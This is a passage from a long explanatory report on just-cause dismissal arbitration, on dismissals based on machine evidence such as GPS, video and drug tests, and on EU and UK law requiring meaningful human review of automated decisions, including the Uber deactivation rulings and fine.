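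Under the harmful error standard, an employer's trivial error doesn't save a worker who plainly deserved dismissal. The standard's weakness is that the arbitrator has to guess what a proper investigation would have found, so much depends on who has the burden of proof. If the employer must prove that the error made no difference, the worker keeps most of the protection that Daugherty wanted. When the burden is on the worker instead, he may have to prove what a witness would have said, even though nobody interviewed her and she has since moved away.

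### Twenty-seven absences at Firestone

Areheart (2023), in *Labor Arbitration Decision, Firestone Building Prods. Co*, applied the harmful error approach to a dismissal based almost entirely on a count of absences. Firestone Building Products dismissed the man in August 2021 under its attendance programme. Four unexcused absences within six months led to a counselling session. After that, each new absence within six months of the previous one moved the employee up a step, from a written warning to a written reprimand, a final warning and then dismissal. An employee left the programme after six months without an absence, but started at the second step if he re-entered it within a year.

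The company's records were poor. It said it had counselled the man in December 2019, but it had no document proving this and he did not remember the session. One document dated his exit from the programme to February 2020 and another to July, while the company's lawyer told the hearing that "February" was a typing error for June. The date mattered because if he had left in February 2020, he would have been out for more than a year when he re-entered in May 2021, and should have gone back to counselling instead of the second step.

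Areheart went through the attendance spreadsheets himself. He counted 27 unexcused absences between July 2018 and August 2021, none of which the man disputed. Under the policy, eight absences over two and a half years could have been enough for dismissal. The company could have disciplined the man earlier than it did, so Areheart concluded that its mistakes had helped the man and were harmless, and he upheld the dismissal.

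The recount is a good example of fresh review, because Areheart would have noticed a wrong total. The recount is less convincing about the warnings. The absence that took the man to the third step was on 22 May 2021, and a manager emailed the union president on 26 May to explain why the man had re-entered at the second step. If the man also learned this only after 22 May, he had no chance to improve between the two steps. But he had almost three months before the final absence, on 13 August.

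Areheart noted in a footnote that, by letting so many earlier absences pass, the company might have given up its right to enforce the policy strictly. This argument might have helped the man, but the union had not raised it, and Areheart wrote that he would not "construct an argument the parties themselves did not make". Dunsford would presumably have approved, but an arbitrator working through Daugherty's list would have had to consider the argument, because the list's notes on even-handedness cover employers that become strict after being lax.

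Programmes of this kind also limit what a reviewer can do. Mittenthal and Vaughn argue that "no-fault" attendance plans, which count most absences whatever the cause, seem inconsistent with just cause. The arbitrator can check whether the employee was absent and whether an exception applies, but not whether the absence was misconduct or whether dismissal was a reasonable response. They call this remaining role "a hollow mechanical function". A reviewer of Amazon's termination notices, which followed from a count of warnings, would face the same limits.

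### Complaints without names at Kaiser

At Kaiser Permanente Northwest, a health-care provider, the flawed procedure undermined the charge itself. Kaiser dismissed an oncology and pharmacy technician with more than nine years' service, alleging problems with workflow and with how the technician treated colleagues. According to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026), a summary of the award, the union argued successfully that the investigation was inadequate and rested mainly on hearsay from complainants whom Kaiser did not identify. Kaiser also had not told the technician before the dismissal what the specific violations were. The arbitrator, Shianne Scott, found no just cause.

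Hearsay here means an accusation by somebody who does not appear at the hearing. Labor Notes' *Using 'Just Cause' to Defend Against Unfair Discipline* (2019) advises union members that hearsay does not support a severe penalty. Firestone had relied on hearsay too, since its personnel manager knew of the missing counselling session only from a colleague. But the Firestone worker could check every absence against his own memory, while the Kaiser technician could not say "I wasn't on shift that day" without knowing which day the complaint was about. That fault would probably defeat the employer's case under either approach, because nobody can tell how the technician might have replied.

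The award is more striking because the technician was working under a last chance agreement, in which an employer keeps or reinstates a worker on the understanding that the next offence will mean dismissal. Arbitrators usually enforce these agreements.

Scott had ruled similarly against Multnomah County in September 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Case* (2025) says the county did not provide its final report in time before suspending an employee, and the suspension relied mainly on hearsay and lacked specifics. She does not simply side with employees, though. In another Kaiser award, which Bloomberg Law summarised in March 2026, she found a nurse guilty of gross misconduct towards a patient but reduced the penalty because the evidence and circumstances did not justify dismissal.

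### Results in 1,432 Minnesota cases

Individual awards cannot show how often any of this changes the result. Most researchers who tried to find out used awards that commercial publishers had chosen to print, and a study in Michigan found that those differed from unpublished ones. Minnesota's records are better because arbitrators on the state's roster must file their awards with its Bureau of Mediation Services, unless a private employer or its union objects. Bognanno and colleagues read 1,432 dismissal awards that 74 arbitrators issued there between 1982 and 2005, and recorded 36 features of each.

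| Result | Awards | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal upheld | 750 | 52.4% |
| Reinstated without back pay | 249 | 17.4% |
| Reinstated with partial back pay | 149 | 10.4% |
| Reinstated with full back pay | 284 | 19.8% |

Arbitrators changed almost half the decisions that reached them, so they were clearly not approving whatever employers had done. The figures don't measure whether those changes were correct.

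*How and Why Labor Arbitrators Decide Discipline and Discharge Cases*, an earlier paper by Cooper, Bognanno and Befort on the same awards, found that workers reinstated without back pay had lost an average of 8.67 months' pay. When employers chose suspension, it typically lasted about a week. The reinstated workers' loss depended largely on how long the case took. Slow cases also ended in reinstatement less often. Arbitrators reinstated 60% of workers when the award came within about three months of the dismissal, but 34% when it took two years or more. Both groups were small, and the slow cases may have been weaker from the start.

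Only 135 awards, or 9.4%, used Daugherty's seven questions as a framework, and 24 of the 74 arbitrators did so at least once. That is far less than the "widespread acceptance" that textbooks describe. But the count probably understates his influence, because it excludes awards in which the arbitrator asked about warnings and investigations without following the whole list. Bognanno and colleagues mention a 2009 study in which David Dilts and James Moore concluded that the vast majority of 256 published awards applied at least some of the seven questions.

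To see which features went with which results, the team used ordinal logistic regression, a statistical method for ranked outcomes, here ordered from best to worst for the employer. The model controlled for the type of offence, the year, each side's use of lawyers and the individual arbitrator, among other things. In a typical case, the dismissal had a 53.1% chance of being upheld.

| Feature of the case | Awards | Change in the employer's chance, in percentage points |
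|---|---|---|
| Arbitrator used the seven tests | 135 | +4.3 (not significant) |
| Award named "preponderance of the evidence" | 142 | −9.8 (not significant at the 5% level) |
| Award named "clear and convincing" evidence | 174 | −19.5 |
| Award named "beyond a reasonable doubt" | 29 | −19.9 |
| Worker was on a last chance agreement | 162 | +22.3 |

Arbitrators who used the seven tests upheld 77 of the 135 dismissals, or 57%. The researchers had expected the tests to make it harder for employers to win, since each question is another requirement to meet. The standard error implies a range for the tests' effect from about 7 percentage points against the employer to about 15 in its favour, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. The tests may also help some employers and hurt others, since an employer with good records can use them to show that it did everything right.

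The standard of proof was associated with a much larger difference in outcomes. When an arbitrator named the "clear and convincing" standard, the employer's chance of winning was about 20 percentage points lower than when the award named no standard. That standard is stricter than "preponderance of the evidence", which requires only that the employer's case be more persuasive than the worker's, but less strict than the criminal courts' "beyond a reasonable doubt". Three-quarters of awards named no standard, and Bognanno and colleagues infer that those arbitrators were probably applying preponderance.

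The standard alone may not have caused the whole drop, because arbitrators choose the standard themselves and state it in the same document as the result. An arbitrator who already doubts the employer's evidence may name a strict standard to explain the decision. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that an organisation's review policy should say how sure the reviewer must be before letting a decision stand. Many arbitrators did not apply a stricter standard even where textbooks say they should. Among 648 cases involving criminal charges or conduct such as dishonesty or violence, 15.1% of awards required clear and convincing evidence.

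Outcomes also depended on who the arbitrator was. Cooper and colleagues found that arbitrators with law degrees upheld 49% of dismissals, while those without upheld 59%. Bognanno and colleagues found a similar pattern for arbitrators who were practising lawyers, after allowing for other features of the cases. Employers also did better when they had a lawyer and the union did not.

The reasons arbitrators gave did not always match the statistics. In 23% of the awards that reduced discipline because of mitigating factors, the arbitrator cited the worker's length of service. Yet in the regression on dismissals, long service had no significant effect. Perhaps arbitrators mention it to support a decision they have reached on other grounds. Bognanno and colleagues suggest instead that employers may avoid dismissing long-serving workers when they expect to lose, so that only the stronger cases against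 these workers reach a hearing.

The team calls these results provisional, and it is uncertain how far they apply outside Minnesota. Earlier studies of published awards from 1963 to 1986 found that arbitrators upheld between 46% and 51% of dismissals, so the roughly even split does not seem peculiar to Minnesota. Public employers are probably over-represented, since private ones could keep their awards out of the files. The awards also cover only dismissals that a union chose to fight and the two sides failed to settle, so they are a poor guide to dismissals in general.

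The data lack the most useful fact for judging the disagreement between Daugherty and Dunsford. The researchers recorded whether an arbitrator used the seven questions but not whether a single "no" decided the case, so we cannot tell from these awards how often a faulty investigation alone saved a worker's job. The newest award in the data dates from 2005. The recent awards by Areheart and Scott show that arbitrators still examine how an employer reached its decision, but they are too few to update the percentages.

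## Dismissals based on machine evidence: GPS, cameras and drug tests

The Firestone dismissal rested on a spreadsheet of absences that an arbitrator could recount by hand. In other dismissals, the evidence comes straight from a device, such as a GPS tracker in a truck, a camera on the factory floor or a laboratory instrument that detects a drug in a driver's urine. These cases are the closest precedent for automated decisions, although a manager usually still decides what to do about the evidence, because the main evidence against the worker comes from a machine, which nobody can question the way they would question a foreman.

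### The UPS clause

Article 6 of the *National Master United Parcel Service Agreement* (2023), the contract between the delivery company UPS and the Teamsters, the union for its drivers and package handlers, bars UPS from disciplining an employee "based solely upon information received from GPS, telematics, or any successor system" that tracks the employee's movements. (Telematics are sensors that report on a vehicle and how someone drives it.) Before dismissing anyone for a violation, the company must confirm it "by direct observation or other corroborating evidence". If GPS shows a truck outside a house for forty minutes, a manager would need more evidence to dismiss the driver, such as a neighbour who saw the driver asleep at the wheel.

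The contract doesn't define corroborating evidence. To be useful, the evidence has to come from somewhere other than the tracking system. A supervisor's signed report that only describes the GPS map adds no information.

The previous contract protected only drivers, and mainly against dismissal. The 2023 version covers all employees and all discipline but keeps some of the old wording. The sentence on corroboration still mentions only discharge, so it is unclear how much extra evidence UPS needs for a suspension. Another sentence seems to allow a warning notice based solely on tracking data if a manager has already counselled the employee about an identical infraction.

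A large exception also lets UPS rely on tracking data alone if the employee was dishonest, which the contract defines as acting, or failing to act, with intent to defraud the company. Teamsters for a Democratic Union (TDU), a dissident group within the union, attacked an earlier version of this exception in *Technology Harassment and "Dishonesty"* (2013). It said UPS had fired drivers for "dishonesty" over common practices that managers sometimes encouraged, such as recording an attempted delivery for a package they had missed. TDU wrote that these dismissals had nothing to do with stealing, yet had repeatedly been upheld when challenged. It added in *Technology & Discipline*, a leaflet on the same contract, that UPS alleged dishonesty in "the vast majority of terminations based on technology". TDU gave no count, and it was arguing with the union's leadership at the time, so the size of the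 problem is uncertain.

A later contract added that a driver's failure to remember accurately what the technology shows is not dishonesty in itself. This protects a driver who wrongly guesses where he was at 2:10 last Tuesday. The exception otherwise remains, but the Teamsters (2023) did not mention it in their summary for members, where they wrote that the new language stops UPS from issuing "any discipline based solely on technology".

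One argument for the exception is that people who cheat their employer try to do it where nobody can see them. But dishonesty depends on what the driver intended, which a GPS trace cannot show. This means the contract drops the need for corroboration in the cases where tracking data proves least. How much this matters depends on how strictly the arbitrator makes the company prove intent.

### Forty-two minutes at Target

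In January 2017, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility, dismissed a technician who had worked there for seventeen years without any discipline. The company had compared her job log with GPS data from her truck. She pressed "en route", "on site" and "complete" in the log for each job, and the GPS unit reported the truck's position every ten minutes or every mile. The company counted about 22 false log entries in four days.

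Pacific Gas and Electric concluded that a technician was running errands because her truck had been parked at a Target store for 42 minutes one day and at a pharmacy for 28 minutes the day before. In *Pacific Gas and Electric Company and International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers* (January 2019), arbitrator Hoh refused to assume this. The data didn't show whether she was shopping or had parked to update her records, which company policy allowed.

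GPS also showed long periods at her home, including more than two hours in one shift. Nobody disputed this location, and she said she lived on her route and waited there between calls. PG&E had a rule against this but had announced it only by having it read aloud at a noisy meeting, and there was some evidence that other technicians waited at home too. Hoh held that she had not received proper notice, the subject of the first of Daugherty's seven questions, so the charge failed even though the GPS data was accurate.

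That left the false log entries, and both sides agreed that PG&E had to prove she meant to deceive. Hoh considered whether she had gained money or avoided work, whether a mistake was unlikely, and whether she had done it repeatedly. Most of the entries, such as pressing "complete" after driving away, gained her nothing, and he treated them as minor violations. But on four occasions she had logged herself as travelling to a job while the truck stood still, mostly at her home. Hoh inferred from those that she meant to deceive, although nobody had watched her. Her own log entries were evidence independent of the GPS.

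He reduced the dismissal to a 90-day suspension without pay. Her record and an earlier PG&E case counted in her favour. In the earlier case, a technician claimed 49 hours, spent about nine of them completing jobs and received one day of paid leave.

The award also shows how hard it is to answer a precise record from memory. The employee suggested that calls from dispatch or customers' questions about bills might have delayed her, but weeks later she often couldn't say what had happened on a particular job. An employer with this kind of evidence should ask about it within days. A careful human reviewer can also get a timeline wrong. Hoh excused her vague answers at one meeting, saying it took place more than a year after her dismissal, but the dates in his award put it about a month after.

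### Keeping the data out

Four years later, GPS evidence failed at PG&E for a different reason. In a 2015 agreement with the union, the company had said it did not intend to use its vehicle-tracking system for discipline, with exceptions for conduct such as recklessness. It used the system to investigate overtime claims at its yard in Napa, and dismissed five men. Hirsch (2023), in *Decision and Award*, ruled on the case of a foreman with 29 years' service. Another arbitrator had already held that PG&E broke the agreement by relying on the data, so Hirsch threw out every charge that depended even partly on it. He refused to guess what the investigator would have concluded without it.

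Eight of the thirteen charges failed for that reason, and two failed because supervisors had applied an overtime rule inconsistently. The three that were upheld were based on paperwork. On two days, the foreman's timecards showed no paid meal, but his expense records showed one. On the third, he had claimed 4.75 hours at double pay for a job on which the crew apparently did no work that day.

PG&E's main investigator, a retired employee, compared records and visited job sites, but the company did not ask him to interview anyone. One of his charges was that the crew took far too long on a job in May 2018. According to the union, the crew had to wait until after one o'clock for workers to finish marking the underground utilities. The tracking system would have shown the truck parked at the site whether or not that was true. Hirsch never ruled on the union's explanation because he had already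 excluded the charge.

The foreman got his job back more than four years after his dismissal, without back pay. Hirsch wrote that without the agreement the foreman would have been in "a far more serious predicament". Excluding the data held PG&E to its promise but did not establish whether the data was accurate. By the time of the award, PG&E was allowed to use such data for discipline.

Contracts that restrict cameras can leave a gap like the one at UPS. At an Autoliv plant in Ontario, a lift-truck driver reported that he had spilled a barrel and hit a mirror. The company watched that day's video, decided that he had also taken very long breaks, and dismissed him. Its contract lets it use the cameras to discipline misconduct but not to police productivity or performance. The union called the review a fishing expedition and said managers should have watched only the two incidents. Crljenica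 (2026), in *Award on Union Motion*, found no such limit in the contract and admitted the video, which is the company's only evidence. Crljenica had not yet watched the video or ruled on the dismissal, but he thought that breaks as long as the company described were unlikely to be only a productivity issue. So a worker's protection under such a contract may depend on whether the employer treats a long break as low productivity or as misconduct ("time theft").

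Workers sometimes say the device was wrong. Canadian HR Reporter's *GPS data ‘very reliable’ despite union assertion* describes a driver whose log book contradicted the GPS data and who said he had told the company about a faulty speedometer. The arbitrator accepted the company's records as reliable and upheld the dismissal. However, the driver was on probation, and the question was largely whether the company had judged him unsuitable in good faith. Video leaves less room to dispute what happened. HRD's *Safety trumps progressive discipline as arbitrator upholds firing for safety violation* describes a worker at the food distributor Sysco who denied the conduct until he was confronted with footage from his vehicle, and then admitted it. GPS data alone rarely produces that kind of corroboration.

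### How a drug test becomes a positive result

US transport regulators have gone further and prescribed each step between a machine's result and its consequences. The Department of Transportation (DOT) requires drug tests for truck drivers, pilots and others whose mistakes could kill people. Under DOT's *49 CFR Part 40*, a test proceeds as follows:

1. A collector divides the sample, usually urine, between two sealed bottles.
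2. The laboratory runs a screening test on the first bottle, which quickly clears most samples.
3. If the screening test suggests a drug, the laboratory runs a confirmatory test by a more exact method, which identifies the drug and measures how much is there.
4. A medical review officer, who must be a licensed physician, offers the employee an interview and decides whether there is a legitimate medical explanation.
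5. If the officer verifies the result as positive, the employee has 72 hours to request a test of the second bottle, called the split specimen, at another laboratory.

The confirmatory test corrects most of the screening test's mistakes, and the split specimen gives some protection against errors in handling the first bottle. The physician's review is needed because even a correct laboratory result can mislead. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Medical Review Officer Manual* (2004), a positive result alone does not show that someone uses drugs illegally. The person may have a prescription.

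*Medical Review Officers and the Verification Process*, in the eCFR, requires this physician to speak to the employee personally, by phone or face to face. Assistants may schedule the call but may not ask for medical information. If the officer's office can't reach the employee after at least three attempts over 24 hours, it asks the employer to pass on a message, without saying that the test was positive. The officer may skip the interview only if the employee declines it, fails to call within 72 hours of getting the employer's message, or can't be found within ten days. An employee who missed the deadline because of a serious illness, for example, has 60 days to ask the officer to reopen the case.

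Unless the employer has a special waiver, it learns of the laboratory's finding only after the officer has verified it. This avoids a problem that worried both Daugherty and the union lawyer Bruce Miller, because no manager has yet taken a position that the officer would have to overturn. The officer may not profit from the employer's choice of laboratory, and must pass an examination, then retrain and pass another every five years.

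In the interview, the officer names the drug and asks for an explanation. The employee normally has to prove the explanation, and may get up to five extra days to find evidence. If the employee produces a prescription, the officer checks that it is genuine but is not allowed to question whether the doctor should have written it. If the explanation is valid, the officer reports the test as negative.

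For small amounts of morphine or codeine, the burden of proof shifts to the officer, because poppy seeds can leave traces of both. If the level is below 15,000 nanograms per millilitre of urine and the laboratory has found no marker of heroin, the officer may verify a positive only with clinical evidence of unauthorised use, such as recent needle tracks. Without it, the officer must report a negative, even if the employee offers no explanation. This corroboration rule is more careful than the one at UPS because it applies where an innocent explanation is most likely and specifies what kind of evidence is needed.

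The procedure is a good model of human review because the physician considers evidence the laboratory never had. The laboratory establishes that the drug is present, and the physician then asks why. By contrast, Cigna's doctors, according to the former employees, looked at little more than the codes the software had already compared.

The officer's job is narrow, however. An employee may say that someone slipped amphetamines into her drink, or that her employer had no grounds to test her. The officer cannot clear her for either reason, even if she is telling the truth. An arbitrator may not overturn the officer's medical judgment either, but can still decide that a positive test does not justify dismissal. FreightWaves' *Arbitrator finds positive drug test for cocaine insufficient to prove just cause* describes one such decision. The company's handbook did not mention zero tolerance, and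 the company had kept other drivers after off-duty charges or convictions for driving under the influence. The company asked a federal court to set the decision aside.

### How often the officers change a result

One large database of officers' decisions includes about 423,000 federally regulated urine tests from 2006 and 2007. Laboratories reported about 1.4% of them as positive, and officers changed roughly 9 to 15% of those positives to negative. The rate varied widely by drug. Officers upheld more than 99% of positives for cocaine and marijuana, but reversed 70% of those for opiates in 2006 and 82% in 2007. For amphetamines, which doctors prescribe for attention disorders, the reversal rate rose from 38% to 59% over the same period.

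The officers were evidently responding to what employees told them, because the same procedure produced very different results for cocaine and opiates. The cocaine figures alone might suggest a rubber stamp, but far fewer people have a lawful medical reason to take cocaine than codeine. Even when the officers reversed a result, the laboratory had usually been right that the drug was present. Without the interview, employers would have treated most of the people in the opiate group as drug abusers.

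Nobody rechecked the officers' decisions, so the figures do not show how many were right. Officers can disagree, especially in private testing programmes that have no federal rules. One trainer reported that officers who discussed ambiguous cases in his courses split about evenly among calling the test positive, calling it negative and cancelling it. His examples included a worker who took a spouse's painkiller and one with a three-year-old prescription.

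The figures are also old. *National, Regional, and State Trends in Workplace Urine Drug Testing Results* (Baylor, Mitchell and colleagues, 2008) found that reversals were already increasing between 2003 and 2005. Transport tests now also cover prescription painkillers such as oxycodone and hydrocodone. When private employers tested for those two in 2006 and 2007, officers reversed at least 65% of the positives, so the overall reversal rate in transport may well be higher today. In 2023 HHS began requiring officers to report twice a year on the laboratory positives they changed to negative, but only for tests of federal agencies' own employees.

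### Records and predictions

A GPS trace or a video records an event at a particular time and place. The record may be incomplete or occasionally wrong, but a receipt or a witness can confirm what happened. Many AI systems instead produce a score, such as the probability that a customer is committing fraud or that an employee will perform badly next year, and a witness can't confirm a probability or an event that hasn't happened yet.

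A reviewer can sometimes get around this by asking which facts produced the score. If a fraud score is based on three refunds to the same bank card, the reviewer can check the refunds and ask the customer about them. If nobody can say which facts produced the score, the reviewer has nothing to corroborate, and a rule like the one at UPS would in effect ban acting on the score.

A recent arbitration award at the US Postal Service is closer to the problem of scores than the GPS cases are. According to the postal workers' union, in APWU's *Vehicle Maintenance Estimated Repair Times Cannot Be Used for Discipline* (2026), the arbitrator Shyam Das ruled that managers cannot use the Postal Service's list of estimated repair times to discipline mechanics or judge their pace of work. They also cannot routinely make mechanics explain why a job took longer than estimated. Managers cannot tell from the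 estimate whether a mechanic who took longer on a brake job was slow or had found a rusted bolt.

The drug-testing procedure is also hard to apply to a model's scores. It depends on a second test that works differently from the first, whereas running a model again mostly repeats its mistakes, and another model trained on the same data may share them. It also depends on explanations that a document can prove. A prescription settles most disputes about codeine, but no document can prove that someone will not default on a loan. The physicians had time for interviews because only about 6,000 of 423,000 tests came back positive over two years, while Cigna's software sent its doctors fifty times as many denials in two months as there were positive tests in that whole period.

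## What the law now counts as real human involvement

The US drug-testing rules specify how many times a physician must phone the employee and when to give her the benefit of the doubt. Laws on automated decisions are far less exact. Most require only "meaningful" human involvement and leave regulators and courts to work out what the human has to do. The resulting rules differ most on whether the reviewer's power to change the decision is enough, and on who has to prove that someone actually considered it.

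### Europe's rule against decisions by software alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them just as seriously. An organisation can still automate such a decision if the person explicitly consents, if a contract makes it necessary or if a law authorises it. If it relies on consent or a contract, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

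The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a company could have an employee click "confirm" on each decision and argue that Article 22 no longer applied. Europe's data regulators tried to prevent this with a guideline. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch regulator, quotes its key passage. Under the guideline, a company "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement", and its oversight of a decision must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

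In one example from the Dutch draft, software flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and a reviewer sees that he had a dentist's appointment that day. If the reviewer cannot take such facts into account, the decision may still count as solely automated. In another, a manager notices that an alert about poor performance belongs to a different employee. She has the authority to correct the system but has never been shown how, so she cannot use it. The regulator sets no minimum time for a review, since that depends on the case, but it treats daily targets as a reason for concern. It had published its guidelines by the end of July 2025, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Dutch government notice.

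In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to some decisions that a human makes. The case concerned Schufa, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the score to lenders. According to a paper from the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal, the ruling means that automated decision-making has taken place if the lender's decision depends mainly on the score, even if a person takes the final step. A bank is therefore still subject to Article 22 if a loan officer signs the refusal letters but refuses everybody below a certain score.

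### A symbolic act

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had applied similar reasoning to dismissals some months earlier, on 4 April 2023, when it ruled on drivers' cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud. Uber said that specialists in its Kraków office had investigated and made the decisions themselves, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

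The appeal judges concluded that the human involvement in Uber's decisions was not much more than a purely symbolic act, so Article 22 applied. Uber had not explained enough about what the staff did or how qualified they were, and nobody had heard the drivers' side. In the Ola case, software had deducted money from drivers' pay for trips it classified as invalid, with no human taking part.

An arbitrator would recognise the objection to the Kraków reviews, since Daugherty also wanted the employee to have a "day in court" before the employer decided. But the Dutch judges ruled on what information the companies owed the drivers about these decisions, and did not decide whether anyone had cheated.

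### The fine of €824,990,000

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained about Uber to the CNIL, France's data regulator, on behalf of 171 drivers. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint concerned what Uber told drivers about their data, how it transferred the data outside the EU, and how it automatically disconnected drivers from the app. Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, so the Dutch regulator led the investigation. It fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 over the information given to drivers and €290 million in July 2024 over the transfers.

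The part about disconnections took two more years. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch regulator announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber, the second-largest under the GDPR after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023. The fine covers events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems suspended the accounts of drivers flagged for suspected fraud and of drivers with low customer ratings. Drivers whose ratings stayed low lost their accounts permanently, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

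According to the CNIL, the Dutch regulator considered Uber's decisions to block drivers' accounts automated because of "the complete absence of human intervention", and serious because a driver with a blocked account earns nothing from the app. "A computer should not make decisions on its own that have major consequences," said Monique Verdier, the regulator's deputy chair, who added that a human should have looked at the decisions first. The regulator also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automation.

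Uber disputes both the facts and the amount. Toby Sterling of Reuters reported the company's defence in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The systems suspended drivers who seemed to have taken needless detours to raise the fare, or accepted trips they never meant to complete. Uber said these suspensions were usually brief, that it never closed such accounts permanently without human review, and that drivers could dispute a suspension.

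The regulator's findings on fraud concern only the temporary suspensions, so much of this is compatible with them. Neither human review before a permanent closure nor a chance to complain helps a driver whose income has already stopped. Uber's better argument is that a short suspension may not be serious enough for Article 22 to apply, and that depends on how long the suspensions lasted.

The regulator says software permanently closed some accounts over ratings, while Uber says it has never automated a permanent closure. A court could settle this from Uber's records if they show who closed each account and what that person looked at.

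Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe were deactivated for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year of the period and leaves out the fraud suspensions. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) notes that the regulator has not published a total either. The legal maximum is 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, regardless of how many people it harmed. For Uber that is about €1.78 billion, so the fine was a little under half the maximum.

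Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court has given a final judgment. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

Because the regulator found no human involvement, the decision gives little guidance on how good a review has to be. The Kraków ruling is more useful to a company that employs reviewers. Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning it from an individual right into a list of conditions under which a company may automate decisions. Under the proposal, the fact that a human could have made a decision would not stop a company from leaving it to software. According to PPC Land, the case against Uber would have looked different under that text.

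### The AI Act and platform work

The EU's AI Act starts with the product. Its Article 14 requires companies that build "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes software for hiring, monitoring and dismissing workers, to design them so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do;
- interpret its output correctly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
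- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system.

Another article requires an organisation that uses such a system to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment.

Everything on that list is an ability, so a company could comply with all of it while its overseers approved every output. Article 14 also assumes that people who know about automation bias can resist it, which experiments give some reason to doubt. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors the EU's own institutions, set a higher standard in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It calls oversight "meaningful" if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions, and "effective" if it has a tangible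 good effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. A trained reviewer with full authority who never catches a mistake would meet neither definition.

The EDPS's definitions resemble the test for a rubber stamp, since both depend on whether the review makes a difference. But they have no legal force, because the EDPS was not offering a legal interpretation. It also suggested that when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is deciding alone and design its oversight accordingly.

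The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps such as Uber's, is much more specific. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account, even temporarily, and makes no exception for workers who consent to automation. If it had been in force in 2018, Uber could not have argued about whether a brief suspension was serious enough.

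The worker must also receive written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, and can then ask for a review. The platform has two weeks to give a precise and substantiated reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

The directive also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems and to give them the authority to override decisions. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline these reviewers for using that authority. A rule like that might have helped Debby Day, the Cigna doctor under pressure to work faster. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, including whether they treat workers equally. These rules do not cover warehouse workers with ordinary employment contracts, even if they work with handheld scanners.

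### Britain puts "meaningful" into the statute

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and amended it in 2025. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Companies may now automate most serious decisions if they provide safeguards, though stricter conditions apply when the decision draws on sensitive data such as health records. Under Article 22C, which has applied since 5 February 2026, they must give the people affected information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

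*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data regulator, explains what makes human involvement "meaningful". The reviewer should have the discretion and authority to alter the decision, understand the system's logic and limitations, and consider the data behind the result. The reviewer must do this for every decision, before the organisation applies it to the person. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. An appeal or a monthly sample may be good practice, but the decision still counts as automated.

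In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a certain number of times, and the HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, even though the manager doesn't ask the employee anything. Daugherty would have answered "no" to his question about investigation, because the review might not have revealed that the trains had failed on two of those mornings or that the clock was wrong.

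The draft also excludes systems that only apply a rule a human has set in advance, such as software that rejects payment cards a shop doesn't take. An employer might argue that a termination notice after six written warnings, as at Amazon's Baltimore warehouse, also just applies a preset rule. That would stretch the exclusion well beyond the payment card example, and the final guidance would be better if it ruled this argument out.

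When the ICO looked at how employers use recruitment software, most told it that their tools only supported human decisions, because a hiring manager looked at candidates' scores on a dashboard and chose who went through. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that in practice employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. Managers with many applications often concentrated on the high scorers and were unlikely to look at the rest. In the ICO's case study, the software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but he studies the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO says he has rubber-stamped the red candidates' rejections.

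So the same manager can give one candidate a real review and another none. He may seem conscientious overall, since he spent hours on the applications and disagreed with some of the scores. The ICO says that meaningful involvement has to reach every candidate, and that an employer who can't manage this should admit that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards.

The guidance is apparently not final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and ICO (2026) said when it opened that final guidance would follow. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on advertising dated 13 November, still listed the guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming". The definition in Article 22A is already law, but employers have only draft guidance on what it means. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law on AI "patchy and confused". Its *Human Rights and the Regulation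 of AI* (2026) listed, among other harms, software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause.

### Officials who act on a machine's advice

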